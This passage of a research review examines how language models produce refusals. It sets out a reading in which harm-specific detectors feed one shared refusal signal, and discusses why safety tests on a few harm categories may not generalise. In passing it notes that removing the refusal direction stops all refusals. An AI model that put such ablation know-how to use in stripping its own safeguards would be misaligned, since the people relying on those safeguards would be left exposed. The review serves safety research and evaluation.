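Finding a refusal direction doesn't show which parts of the model produce it. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. They treated each layer's attention as one component and its MLP block as another, and tested which components' contributions to a refusal direction affect behaviour. Between 28% and 48% of the components before the chosen layer accounted for 88% to 101% of the effect.

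The remaining components had almost no effect in two models. In the other two, their effect was noticeable but weaker than that of the selected components, which suggests more redundancy. The selection depended partly on how the search broke ties, but it always included a core of 8 to 12 components. Siu and colleagues therefore claim that their sets are sufficient, not that they are the smallest or only ones.

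This narrows down where the model assembles one refusal signal, but the search pooled harmful prompts from six benchmarks. A component could therefore be in the set because it responds to every harmful request or because it responds strongly to one common kind. Scoring the components separately for each category of harm, much as *C-ΔΘ* does, would distinguish these two cases.

### Different detectors and a shared output

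Many of these results fit a reading in which several different detectors feed one output stage. Let d₁ to dₖ be the signals from detectors for violence, fraud and so on, and let the refusal signal be

R = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ

The model refuses when R passes some threshold. Removing R stops refusals of every kind, and adding to R causes refusals whatever the request. Both would be true even if the detectors that feed into R shared no parts and used unrelated cues. Arditi and colleagues changed R directly, so their experiments can't show how many detectors there are.

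To test this reading, researchers have to look at what happens before R. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* measures how sensitive the refusal direction is to activity in early layers. On a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature represented sexual content. This matches what the reading predicts, since the feature is specific to the subject and affects a general signal. However, one prompt doesn't show that each kind of harm has its own route to R.

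| Part of the reading | Evidence so far | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection differs between kinds of harm | In Qwen2, harmfulness directions differ by category much more than refusal directions do | The differences disappear when each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on the same subject |
| The detectors act through a shared signal | A subject-specific feature influences the refusal direction | Such features change refusal just as much when researchers hold the shared signal fixed |
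| The shared signal serves every kind of harm | Refusal directions are similar across categories, and adding them causes refusals generally | Removing the signal stops refusals of some kinds of harm and leaves others intact |

The third row has the best support for harmful requests, though the cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that the shared stage may have several parts. It has less support for non-compliance in general, since the model still refused some requests after researchers removed the safety direction. The first row has the weakest support because of the problem with subject matter. Researchers could resolve that problem by building matched sets like those of Son and colleagues for violence, fraud and other harms separately. If the directions still differed, and each affected the model's judgment mainly in its own category, varied detection would be much more convincing.

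If this reading is right, a model recognises fraud and violence through different computations, because they rely on different information, but uses the same computation to turn either result into a refusal. It would then be reasonable to call this last stage "the refusal circuit", but misleading to use that name for the whole process.

### Safety claims from a few prompts

A direction or circuit found on a few kinds of harmful request may affect the output in the same way for almost any prompt, because the output stage is shared. But whether it activates for a new kind of harm depends on whether the model detects that harm, which the original prompts may not have tested. If a model has no detector for some harm, R stays low and the model complies, even if R reliably causes refusal on other requests.

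Zhao and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they used harmfulness at the end of the request to flag unsafe text. They trained their detector on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested it on sexual content from a different dataset. The Qwen2 version flagged only 21.5% of the unsafe examples, and the Llama2 version flagged 82.3%. Adding a small number of harmful examples from that dataset to the training data raised these figures to 94.1% and 94.9%.

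Gaps in the original categories are only one possible cause. The improved detectors may partly have learned to flag the new dataset's style, since much of it doesn't consist of instructions and the figures cover only unsafe text. The Llama2 detector also wrongly flagged about 65% of the safe messages in a third dataset, so it is less accurate than it looks. The results still show that a detector that works on familiar harmful prompts can fail on unfamiliar ones.

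Pooled results make it easy to miss failures in particular categories of harmful request. Suppose a developer tests 100 harmful prompts, ten from each of ten categories, and the model refuses them all. If the prompts are a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below about 3%. For any one category, the developer can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 26%, and the test sets no limit on the rate for categories it didn't include.

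Training only the parameters in a refusal circuit, as *SafeEvo* does, might make a model refuse more firmly without helping it recognise harms it currently misses. A developer could test this by leaving whole categories of harm out of both the circuit search and the training, then measuring how often the model refuses requests in those categories and harmless requests about the same subjects.
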